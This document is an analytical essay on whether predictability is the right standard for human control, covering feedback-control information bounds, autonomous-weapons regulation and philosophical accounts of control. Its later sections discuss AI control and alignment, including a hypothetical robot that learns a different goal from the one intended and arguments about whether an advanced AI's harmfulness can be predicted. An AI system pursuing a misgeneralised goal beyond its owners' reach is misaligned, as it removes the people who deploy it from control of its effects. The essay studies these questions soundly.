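The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information rate needed to keep an unstable system from running away, but not the rate needed to keep it close to a target. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that depends on how tightly the controller holds the system. If a controller that has been keeping the system in a steady pattern stops, the system's entropy begins to rise. The initial rate of that rise is the least information per second that the controller must have been using.

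The reasoning is close to Touchette and Lloyd's. In a steady pattern, the controller must remove uncertainty as fast as the system's own behaviour adds it. The controllers in this analysis can only shift the system's state, which removes uncertainty only if the shift depends on that state.

One of their examples is a bit that flips at random, on average γ times per second. The controller tries to keep it at 0, and succeeds for a share p of the time. When control stops, p begins to fall at a rate of γ(2p − 1), because more bits are leaving the right state than returning to it. Multiplying this by the change in entropy for each unit of p gives the minimum information rate:

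γ (2p − 1) ln[p / (1 − p)]

The result is in nats per second, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. At one flip per second, the requirements are:

| Share of time in the right state | Minimum information (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 |

No finite rate would keep the bit right all the time.

The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a right bit by design. To keep the bit right 70% of the time, it flips a wrong bit 2.33 times per second on average and a right bit 0.43 times per second. A controller that never flipped a right bit would need more information, because it would have to establish with certainty that the bit was wrong before each flip. Using the least information therefore means acting partly at random, which makes the controller's individual actions harder to predict.

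The bound also applies to stable systems, for which the data-rate theorem requires no information. For example, a particle in a trap may jiggle at random but always drift back towards the centre. Leaving the variance of its position at the natural value requires no information, but reducing it to a fifth of that value requires at least 5.8 bits in the time the particle typically takes to drift back. Some tasks need very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria find their way towards food using about a hundredth of a bit per second.

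This is a minimum, and some controllers cannot reach it. It applies to holding a steady pattern. Leighton and colleagues leave for future work the problem of moving a system from one state to another by a deadline. They also assume that what the uncontrolled system does next depends only on its present state, which rules out a system with a hidden memory.

### Steering a population by its likely paths

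In *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents* (2006), Smith and Johnson instead relied mainly on forecasting. They simulated 101 agents that repeatedly choose between two options, like traders deciding whether to buy or sell. Each agent has two strategies and uses whichever has done better recently, or sits out if neither has done well enough. Coin tosses settle ties, so the system's future is partly random.

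Smith and Johnson calculated the probability of every possible total at each future step. The likely totals formed corridors, which sometimes narrowed over time. In one run, the forecast corridor crossed a total of 110, a barrier they wanted the population to avoid. They slightly changed the starting mix of strategies, recalculated the corridor and found that it now led away from the barrier.

This is control by bound prediction, since nobody had to know what any agent would do at any step, only where the total was likely to go. But it resembles a plan fixed in advance, because the example involves a single change at the beginning. Smith and Johnson write that the manager needs only minimal knowledge of the population. That seems too optimistic, because they computed their corridors from a complete table of how many agents held each pair of strategies. Someone managing a real market would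 have to estimate that table from the traders' behaviour, and would face the difficulties that Bellot and colleagues describe for a single agent.

### What the theorems assume

Feedback looks easy in these results partly because they assume conditions that real controllers may not have. One is that the controller knows how its actions affect the system. If someone wires the pushes backwards in the doubling example, a system at 0.5 goes to 2, then 5, then 11, even with a perfect sensor. Smaller gaps in knowledge also matter. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives the data rates needed when the controller knows the system's parameters only approximately.

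The controller also needs enough power. Suppose no push can be larger than 1 and a disturbance moves the doubling system to 1.1. Even with the strongest opposing push at every step, the system goes to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6, so its growth can be predicted exactly but not stopped.

Delay has a similar effect. If readings in the doubling example arrive one step late, the controller can guarantee only that x stays between −2 and 2, and each further step of delay doubles that range. With a delay of ten steps, the range is about 1,000 times as wide as with no delay, although the sensor still supplies one bit per step. The pushes also have to be much larger.

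Feedback control requires errors to be reversible, because it responds to them only after they occur. In the flipping-bit example, the first wrong flip comes after one second on average, however much information the controller receives. More information only lets the controller correct it sooner. Late correction is fine for a thermostat, but if the wrong state sets off an explosion, being right 99% of the time is not enough. Preventing the first error requires a limit that is already in place, such as a cut-out that makes the dangerous state impossible. Wiener's demand that people get the purpose right beforehand is most convincing for irreversible errors.

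Finally, the system must not work against its controller. Some of the guarantees hold even when the disturbances are hostile. With a growth factor of 1.5, one bit per step keeps the system within 4 centimetres even if an enemy chooses every disturbance, provided that none exceeds 1 centimetre and the readings are true. But an enemy that can also tamper with the sensor can make it wrong half the time at random, and then the readings carry no information. It could do even more damage by leaving the sensor accurate until the controller relies on it and then falsifying the readings.

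### Does a controller need a model?

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an early account of what controllers need in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a controller faces six kinds of disturbance and has two possible responses, and no single response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. The controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three, because each outcome can result from at most two of the disturbances, one for each response. To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least six responses.

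The proof that the doubling system needs one bit per step uses the same kind of counting. The law sets a minimum number of responses, but a controller with enough responses may still choose the wrong one. The law also doesn't apply to a response like the handbrake, which gives the same outcome for many different disturbances.

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant went further and claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They used "model" in a much weaker sense than the usual one of something people use to make predictions. They showed that the simplest of the best possible regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. A table that matches states to responses would count as a model in this sense, even if nobody could use it to forecast anything, so their claim supports the predictability criterion less than it appears to.

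*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires a model and gives the example of a thermostat, which it says contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". That sense must be weak, because Levine's air conditioner example shows that a thermostat has no model of what its own switch does.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the original theorem doesn't extend far beyond its restricted setting. They prove a broader version, in which an outside observer can interpret a successful system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the model may be trivial, so the theorem can't show that a controller has to predict much.

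### The predictions that feedback still needs

Feedback makes it unnecessary to predict actions far ahead. The one-bit controller holds its system in place forever without a prediction of its next push, and the Ott, Grebogi and Yorke method works on a system whose path nobody can forecast for long. Predicting the outcome isn't a separate requirement either, because working feedback makes the outcome predictable, as with the thermostat.

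Control still requires a short-range prediction of what the system will do if the controller acts in a certain way. This prediction has to stay accurate until the controller can make its next observation and respond. For the bouncing robot, a forecast that starts accurate to a centimetre stays accurate to 10 centimetres for about eight seconds. That is long enough for a controller that observes the robot every second, but far too short for one that observes it once a minute. Slow human reviewers can face the same problem.

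Feedback also depends on predictions that its working conditions will stay within bounds: disturbances won't exceed a certain size, the actuator will be strong enough, and the sensor will stay accurate. The thermostat's owner relies on all three without thinking about them. Feedback can't guarantee these conditions, so somebody has to establish them in advance or monitor them separately.

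## How has predictability worked as a rule for autonomous weapons?

Feedback corrects errors after they occur, which is too late for someone a weapon has killed by mistake. The most serious proposals to make predictability a legal test have therefore been about weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. This can be true of very simple weapons as well as those that use AI.

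### Landmines and ships' guns

An anti-personnel landmine is even simpler than a thermostat. It has one sensor and explodes when enough weight presses on it. Although an engineer can say exactly how it will respond to any footstep, the soldier who lays it can't say when it will explode or whether it will kill an enemy soldier or a child, because that depends on who steps on it and when.

The danger to civilians grows the longer the mine stays active. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that a civilian will step on it. The chance of this happening is about 3% over a month, but 97% over ten years.

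Governments responded by limiting how long mines work, without requiring anyone to predict who would set them off. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites two such limits as precedents for autonomous weapons. A 1907 Hague Convention requires unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines outright, so its members evidently thought time limits were not enough.

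The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, can also find and fire at targets automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres to the ship in ten seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve each shot. The crew can't predict whether or when the gun will fire. But it is built to fire at fast objects approaching the ship, its range is a few kilometres, and the crew can switch it on when they expect an attack and off afterwards. UNIDIR observes that systems like this have caused little concern, and suggests finding out why. The most likely reason is that bound prediction works well for them.

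Predictability hasn't worked perfectly as a rule for autonomous weapons. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses enemy radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The gun's rule was easy to state, but it didn't account for friendly ships in the line of fire.

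The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a wide area and dives on radar transmitters, is a harder case. It attacks as narrow a class of targets as the Phalanx does, but the people who launch it may not know where the radars are or who is near them.

### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", which philosophers later developed into a theory. The group was calling for control over individual attacks, but UNIDIR reports that others soon used the phrase without saying whether they meant control of each attack, the weapon, or certain functions such as selecting targets. Some took it to mean that a person must make every decision to attack. Others thought people could exercise enough control by designing the weapon to work reliably and predictably.

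UNIDIR's paper comes close to stating the predictability criterion, because it holds that a weapon must behave predictably in its environment to be under control. But it adds that this predictability comes largely from the weapon's function and from where and how long it operates, so a weapon that is predictable at sea may not be in a city. It also warns that a predictable action can have a surprising outcome. On this account, people make a weapon predictable mostly by restricting how they use it, which is similar to what the thermostat example suggested.

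### Wallach's doubts

Speaking at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) considered whether predictability could serve as an overriding measure for deciding which of these weapons to allow. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated, with the intended result, within the limits of the task it was designed for. Wallach thought people needed the term because reliability, engineers' traditional standard, was no longer adequate for machines that learn. He also said that predictability comes in degrees, which one could in theory express as a probability.

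One of his doubts was whether anyone could find out that probability. Only exhaustive testing would reveal how a complex weapon behaves, and no army could afford it. Each software fix or new feature can change the weapon's behaviour, so testers have to start again. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, they can never finish.

Wallach also pointed out that equally predictable weapons can carry very different risks. Risk is often calculated as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose a machine gun and a missile each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error. If the machine gun's error would kill one person and the missile's would kill 100,000, the expected numbers of deaths are 0.0001 and 10. He concluded that states should ban most autonomous weapons, including any that could launch nuclear missiles or alter their own programming.

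The case for such a broad ban relies partly on his view that autonomous systems in general are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in ways nobody can explain. That describes a swarm of learning drones much better than a landmine or a Phalanx. His argument about consequences is stronger. If it is right, predictability can't be the overriding measure, because the acceptable level of unpredictability depends on how much harm the weapon can do.

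### Three senses of "predictable"

In a later UNIDIR study of military AI, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a system predictable. They may mean that it performs as well in use as in testing, that they can anticipate its individual actions, or that they can anticipate the effects of using it.

A system can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may work exactly as it did in tests, but its operators can't foresee its turns because they don't know the tunnels, which is why they sent the drone. A landmine performs consistently and has only one possible action, yet the person who lays it can't anticipate whom it will kill. A weapon can therefore be highly predictable in the first sense without being predictable in the third, which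 matters most to the people it might harm.

Predictability also differs from understandability, which concerns why a system does something rather than what it will do. A person can understand the bouncing robot's program completely without being able to predict its position a few minutes ahead. Conversely, soldiers who don't know which features image-recognition software uses may still correctly predict that it will identify tanks, but their predictions may fail when snow covers the tanks.

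Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* treats this second problem as an obstacle to predicting specific outcomes and to holding people accountable for them. The group proposes a legal requirement that people be able to explain how a weapon works, which would rule out some kinds of system.

No single level of predictability suits every use. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises the study as finding that predictability and understandability are neither fixed nor universally measurable, because they depend partly on the operators' knowledge and on the environment. For example, an interceptor that flies for 30 seconds over open sea has to handle far fewer situations than a drone that searches a city for a day, so the same software could be predictable enough for the interceptor but not for the drone.

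### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed rules that combine a predictability requirement with limits on use. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the types of target, how long, how widely and on what scale the weapons operate, and the situations in which they are used, for example by keeping them away from places where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

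Most of these limits make a weapon's effects easier to predict. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how this works for limits on targets. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objects by nature, so they will almost certainly still be lawful targets when the weapon finds them. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature therefore keeps the user's predictions valid for longer.

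The ICRC has also contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner. A soldier can't call a bullet back, but needs to predict only the next second or two. If a weapon searches for hours, someone has to either predict what will be in the area that whole time or keep watching and be able to stop the attack.

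### What the negotiating text requires

States have discussed these ideas mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. The rule covers the weapon's effects, so a user would not have to foresee its individual actions. Prediction alone would not be enough, because a user who knew exactly what harm a weapon would do but could not limit it would still break the rule.

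The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It doesn't define this phrase, but lists measures for achieving it:

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses whether the weapon's use is lawful.
- Its users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning as it operates.
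- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

None of these measures requires anyone to predict each attack. The December text does not contain the word "predictable". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants in the talks wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

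A draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 restored the reference to predictability. The ICRC welcomed that draft's requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also urged states to keep the provisions on predictability.

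By the final week of negotiations, states had reached little agreement on what predictability required. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, Singapore notes that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability a weapon would have to meet. Singapore wanted to restore the qualifier "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia also wanted a qualifier, and argued that a weapon should be predictable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects are lawful. The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

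Another of the United Nations' transcripts of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates that his revised draft of 3 September kept the disputed terms but explained what they meant in this context. He also weakened a related duty, so that states no longer had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and likely effects, only that they could understand them.

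The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The summary by In den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but no requirement that the weapon be predictable. The summary may leave things out, but predictability was clearly not central to the agreement. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

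States also disagree about how much the agreed wording requires of them. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated just before the report's adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that each state should choose its own methods of control.

### The decision of November 2026

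The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start negotiating binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, the Jamaica Gleaner reports.

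The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and again asked for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It cited a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. Existing law still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty makes predictability a separate test for them.

### How predictable is predictable enough?

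The dispute over "adequately" and "sufficiently" matters because neither word sets a threshold. Without one, a government could claim that almost any weapon is predictable enough, and an opponent could claim the opposite.

One reply is that the laws of war already rely on terms that treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", as UNIDIR noted in 2014. Ukraine argued in the September debate that the requirement was only common sense, because any responsible commander must want a weapon to be predictable and reliable. That may be true, but it does little to help a lawyer decide whether a particular weapon meets the requirement.

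A better reply may come from the 1996 rules on scattered mines. When governments regulated how long a mine could stay active, they agreed on numbers, such as 90% and 1 in 1,000, without having to quantify how predictable the mine's victims were. Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks could work the same way for autonomous weapons.

Such limits also affect how strict a threshold needs to be. Suppose a weapon identifies targets correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is 1% if it is allowed one attack and 63% if it is allowed 100. A rule that set only a minimum accuracy for each identification would treat these two uses alike.

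### Tests and battlefields

Even with an agreed threshold, somebody would have to show that a weapon met it. If a weapon passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses under the same conditions, and an enemy has a strong incentive to change those conditions. Spazian and colleagues report that testing may not be able to cover every problem that a complex system might meet in a complex environment. They add that hidden interactions between a weapon's parts, or between the weapon and other systems, can produce unintended effects.

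Defenders of regulation can answer that armies should restrict a weapon to the conditions in which they have tested it. Spazian and colleagues conclude that weapons that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are probably neither technically feasible nor lawful, but that limited autonomy for particular tasks in particular conditions could be both. They were judging the technology of 2021, and their conclusion about feasibility may be out of date. Their legal conclusion depends less on technical progress, because a more capable weapon can still meet situations that its testers never considered.

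Armies may not respect the restrictions, though. UNIDIR observes that armies have always used weapons in ways and places their designers did not intend. A self-destruct timer or a built-in boundary is harder to ignore than an instruction in a manual, but a boundary that relies on satellite navigation can fail if the enemy jams the signal.

Testing can support general forecasts even when it can't identify the next failure. Spazian and colleagues describe this as a paradox for legal responsibility. A commander may be unable to foresee a particular malfunction, but knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail. On one view, this knowledge makes some harm foreseeable, and the commander has a reason to limit the damage a failure could cause.

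### Enemies who can predict

A predictable weapon may also be easier to defeat. If an enemy learns that a defensive gun ignores objects below a certain speed, they can send slow drones. Commanders might therefore prefer weapons that are hard to predict, and a rule requiring predictability could put the countries that followed it at a disadvantage.

But a weapon can be more predictable to its owner than to the enemy. Turing could predict the replies of his Manchester program because he had the code, while an outsider could not. Similarly, a patrol robot could choose its route at random inside a fixed boundary. Its owner would know that it could not leave the boundary, which is the bound prediction the owner needs. The enemy would not know where it was, and so would lack the action prediction that would help them most.

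Some of the conflict remains, because enemies can exploit bounds too. If they know a weapon will never fire near a hospital, they may hide beside one. Soldiers who obey the laws of war face the same problem, and states have not usually treated it as a reason to abandon those laws. Keeping a weapon's rules secret would make them harder to exploit, but other countries would also find it harder to check that the weapon is lawful.

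Making a weapon hard to understand is not a reliable defence either. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article on regulating autonomous weapons, cites an experiment in which researchers designed a turtle's surface so that image-recognition software mistook the turtle for a rifle. An enemy who finds such a trick can predict errors that the software's owner cannot.

A commander's knowledge of one weapon also does not extend to the opposing weapons it will meet. If two opposing systems react to each other within a fraction of a second, their combined behaviour may surprise both sides, even if each system did what its owner expected in every test.

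## Is predictability the right standard for human control?

States negotiating over autonomous weapons spent much of their effort on limits for the weapons and ways to stop them, and they couldn't agree on what "predictable" required. Several philosophical accounts of control don't mention prediction. The predictability criterion claims that prediction is both sufficient and necessary for control. Whether control is possible without prediction depends on how well those two claims hold up against examples.

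### Predictable but uncontrolled

People can predict things they cannot control, such as the eclipse and the runaway train discussed earlier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) argues in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that causing something is different from controlling it, and contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories. The pilot of a model aeroplane can steer it in flight, whereas someone who throws a stone loses control of it on letting go, even though they caused its whole flight and may know exactly where it will land.

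Someone who predicts an outcome and wants it to happen doesn't necessarily control it either. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow. That person will get what they want, but the researchers don't count this as control because the sunrise is a "foregone conclusion" whatever anyone does.

A more practical case is a machine with a known bad goal. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, and learn from tests that it will paint any floor red if it can get paint. They can keep it in the laboratory if they learn this before selling it. But if they learn it only once the robot is in someone's house with a full tin of paint and no off switch, they can predict what it will do just as well but can't stop it.

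The claim that predictability is sufficient for control seems plausible, perhaps because somebody usually decides whether to switch a machine on, and a good forecast is very useful for that decision. Once the machine is running, the forecast helps only if someone can still act on it.

### Unpredictable but controlled

Someone walking a dog on a two-metre lead rarely knows which way it will go next, but most people would say that she controls it. She still relies on predictions that the dog will stay within two metres of her hand, that it will come closer if she pulls, and that the clip will hold. If a small child is holding a mastiff, pulling won't work, and nobody would say the child controls the dog. On an eight-metre lead beside a busy road, the dog may stay within the lead's length and still run in front of a car.

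Employers often know even less about what their employees will do from minute to minute. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose drivers decide how to drive and unload. The company sets routes and schedules, pays a bonus for meeting targets, and reroutes parcels if bad weather closes a road. It has to predict that most parcels will arrive and that drivers will respond to the bonus, but not exactly how each driver will drive or unload.

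In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat a government's use of AI as delegation of this kind. They ask whether people can understand and challenge the AI's decisions, and whether they can reverse the delegation. People can do all three without predicting any particular decision.

A strong enough lead restrains a dog regardless of what it wants, but a delivery driver's contract works because the driver wants to keep the job. The company therefore has to predict something about the driver's motives. A driver who is about to emigrate may not care about a bonus, or about losing the job for stealing parcels.

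### What a defender of the criterion can say

A defender of the predictability standard can accept these examples and reply that each involves some prediction. According to *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, an essay inspired by Dennett's lecture, control depends on both the ways a person can affect a system and their ability to model and predict the relevant parts of their environment. For example, a visitor alone in a chemical plant's control room might have hundreds of working switches but no idea what any of them does. If the plant runs safely all night while she flips them, she has been lucky but hasn't controlled it.

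It is hard to find a case of control that involves no prediction at all. Even trial and error relies on some. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns one of the unmarked taps slightly, feels the water, and turns the tap back if the temperature gets worse. She can't predict what the first turn will do, but she soon has the water as she likes it. She still assumes that a small turn won't scald her, and that a tap that made the water warmer a moment ago will do so again. If the taps swapped functions at random between turns, her method would fail.

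Prediction can also give one agent power over another. Dennett argues that people must keep their thinking private to avoid becoming someone else's puppet, although he thinks many people exaggerate this need into a desire to be absolutely unpredictable. If being easy to predict makes a person easier to control, the same is probably true of many machines.

This makes the necessity claim defensible, but much weaker. Its defenders now require only that people predict the parts of a system's behaviour that matter, so they can't object to a robot merely because nobody knows what path it will take.

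### Does giving an AI the right values require predicting it?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a stronger role for prediction in an essay for a contest on AI risk. They argue that nobody can know what a system values without predicting some of its behaviour. This is their reply to the idea that people could give an advanced AI good values instead of predicting what it will do, just as a spectator can expect a strong chess program to win without foreseeing its moves. Researchers often describe values as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the system favours them. The essay considers three accounts of what such a function is.

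The first account treats a value as a summary of what the system tends to do. Rabbits like carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Likewise, knowing that an AI values human safety means already knowing that it tends to keep people safe, so using its values to predict its behaviour would be circular. But a summary of past behaviour can still support a forecast about a new case. Someone who has often seen a rabbit eat carrots in one garden can reasonably expect it to eat them next door. The inference may fail when conditions change, as Bellot and colleagues showed, but that is a different problem from circularity.

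The second account treats a utility function as something the system learns during training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example is the robot that paints floors red. While it is in the maze, its success doesn't show whether it has learned to find the square or to favour the colour red. Its makers could release it and see what happens, which would be reckless with a dangerous system, or find some other way to predict what it will do.

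People might try to read the goal from the robot's internal workings, for example. If that counts as prediction, the argument shows only that people need some evidence about how a system will behave before they trust it. That is true, but the predictability criterion usually requires much more.

On the third account, engineers build the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that knowing this function would solve the prediction problem, but they call it a "technological fantasy" for the systems most likely to reach general intelligence. Developers of those systems specify an error for training to reduce, and one can infer little from it about what the finished system will pursue.

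Simple machines often have built-in goals, so this objection doesn't apply to a thermostat. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede too much about what knowing a machine's goal would achieve. Predicting the result also requires knowing what the machine can do and what it is connected to, as Levine's thermostat with an air conditioner showed.

The most important reply uses a point they make themselves. They write that nobody has to predict every output of an AI, only whether the results will fall within some target set, such as the futures in which humanity survives. This is a bound prediction. If the argument works, it shows that alignment requires bounds, which can hold even when nobody has any idea what the system will do next.

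They also argue that such bounds may be impossible to establish for certain. Suppose a fairly simple method could tell whether a highly intelligent AI would cause harm. The AI could apply the method to itself and learn what it would decide before it had weighed the reasons. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation in advance, and conclude that no such method can exist.

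The assumption is plausible for open choices, such as what to have for dinner, but much less so for physical limits. A prisoner in a locked cell can be practically certain that he will sleep there tonight, whatever he decides. Similarly, an AI could learn that it has no way to open a door and still not know what it will decide to do. The argument is therefore much more relevant to bounds that depend on a system's choices than to bounds that depend on its abilities.

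Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, since people often predict their own choices with some confidence. But they doubt that anyone can put reliable margins of error on such forecasts for advanced AI. They also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that a controller would have to be about as complex as the AI itself. The theorem offers little support for this claim because it uses "model" in a very weak sense.

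In the discussion under *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter version of the essay, one reader objected that most people working on AI safety had already given up on guarantees. The reply was that certainty was irrelevant, and that anyone who had hoped to avoid prediction by engineering values into an AI should become more pessimistic on learning that this doesn't work. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that people need to predict more than bounds on a system's behavior.

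### Control as steering or getting what one wants

By Dennett's definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A motorist controls a car because she can make it turn left or right, speed up or stop. On ice she loses some control, even if she can predict the skid.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. They are less concerned with whether people can constrain a particular machine than with whether people can get what they want. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. Their account has four requirements:

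- **Setting goals.** A person or group must be able to choose goals and replace them when they fail or circumstances change.
- **A control loop.** Whatever they use to pursue a goal must sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- **Enough capacity.** It must be able to deal with disturbances. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would fail this requirement, however powerful its heater.
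- **Aligned goals.** The goals of the parts must fit those of the whole where they affect each other. A delivery company needs drivers who try to deliver parcels, but it needn't care whether they want to learn the guitar.

On this account, control is relative to a person and a goal. The company may control whether parcels arrive on time, while the driver controls how the truck takes a corner. Control requires some prediction, because a good decision must consider what an intervention will do. But Chin and colleagues also require responses to events nobody predicted, and argue that a system prepared for only a few expected situations isn't properly in control.

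They leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled by context. Two people could therefore apply the definition to the same machine and disagree.

In *The Control Paradox*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020) explains that people often introduce technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that machines are taking control away from them. Chin and colleagues think the paradox involves a real trade-off, in which more control in some areas tends to mean less in others. They compare this to a shepherd who can use a dog to move the whole flock without directly controlling each sheep.

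Fearing a loss of control is different from losing control, though. Most people will happily let a thermostat control when the heater runs, unless the thermostat breaks and they can't work the heater by hand.

### Control as responsiveness and responsibility

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from moral responsibility. It adapts philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. For example, someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go out. His behaviour comes from his own mind but doesn't respond to a reason he recognises, so he lacks the kind of control that responsibility requires.

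Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into a *tracking* condition for machines. A system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a weapon would have to behave differently if children were near its target. The system includes both the machine and the people who operate it.

Good results so far don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image-recognition software that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Someone could have predicted its answers to the usual photographs very accurately, even though it wasn't tracking the right facts.

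Tracking is more permissive about which reasons count. The reasons can belong to a designer or legislator instead of the operator, and they can be bad. A machine that serves a wicked purpose may therefore be under meaningful human control. People may also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and so about whether a machine meets the condition.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and is involved in designing or operating it. People judge drunk drivers in a similar way. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink beforehand. Similarly, a pilot who cannot override an aircraft's collision-avoidance system at a crucial moment may still be responsible if he could have checked earlier whether the system would let him do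 what he ought to do, and didn't.

Tracing doesn't require anyone to predict a particular outcome. People who toss a coin to settle an important matter can't predict how it will land, but others can still hold them responsible for the outcome. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) ask for more understanding than tracing does, because they think people must understand how an AI makes its decisions and be able to correct it, as well as being accountable for it.

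### A vacuum cleaner behind a closed door

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives straight until it hits something, then turns by a random angle. Its owner leaves it running for an hour in a closed room of 20 square metres with nothing fragile on the floor. It sweeps a strip 25 centimetres wide at 30 centimetres per second, or 4.5 square metres a minute. If its passes fall evenly across the room, the share of the floor it has missed after t minutes is about

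e^(−4.5t/20)

which is 11% after ten minutes, 1% after twenty and 0.1% after thirty. The owner can't predict its path, but she can predict that the floor will be clean and that the robot will still be in the room.

Now suppose the front door opens straight into this room, and somebody has left it open. The doorway takes up 5% of the room's edge, and the robot reaches the edge about five times a minute. If it is equally likely to arrive anywhere along the edge, the chance that it is still inside after t minutes is about

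0.95^(5t)

or 28% after five minutes and 0.6% after twenty. An owner who knows that the door is open can predict almost with certainty that the robot will get out.

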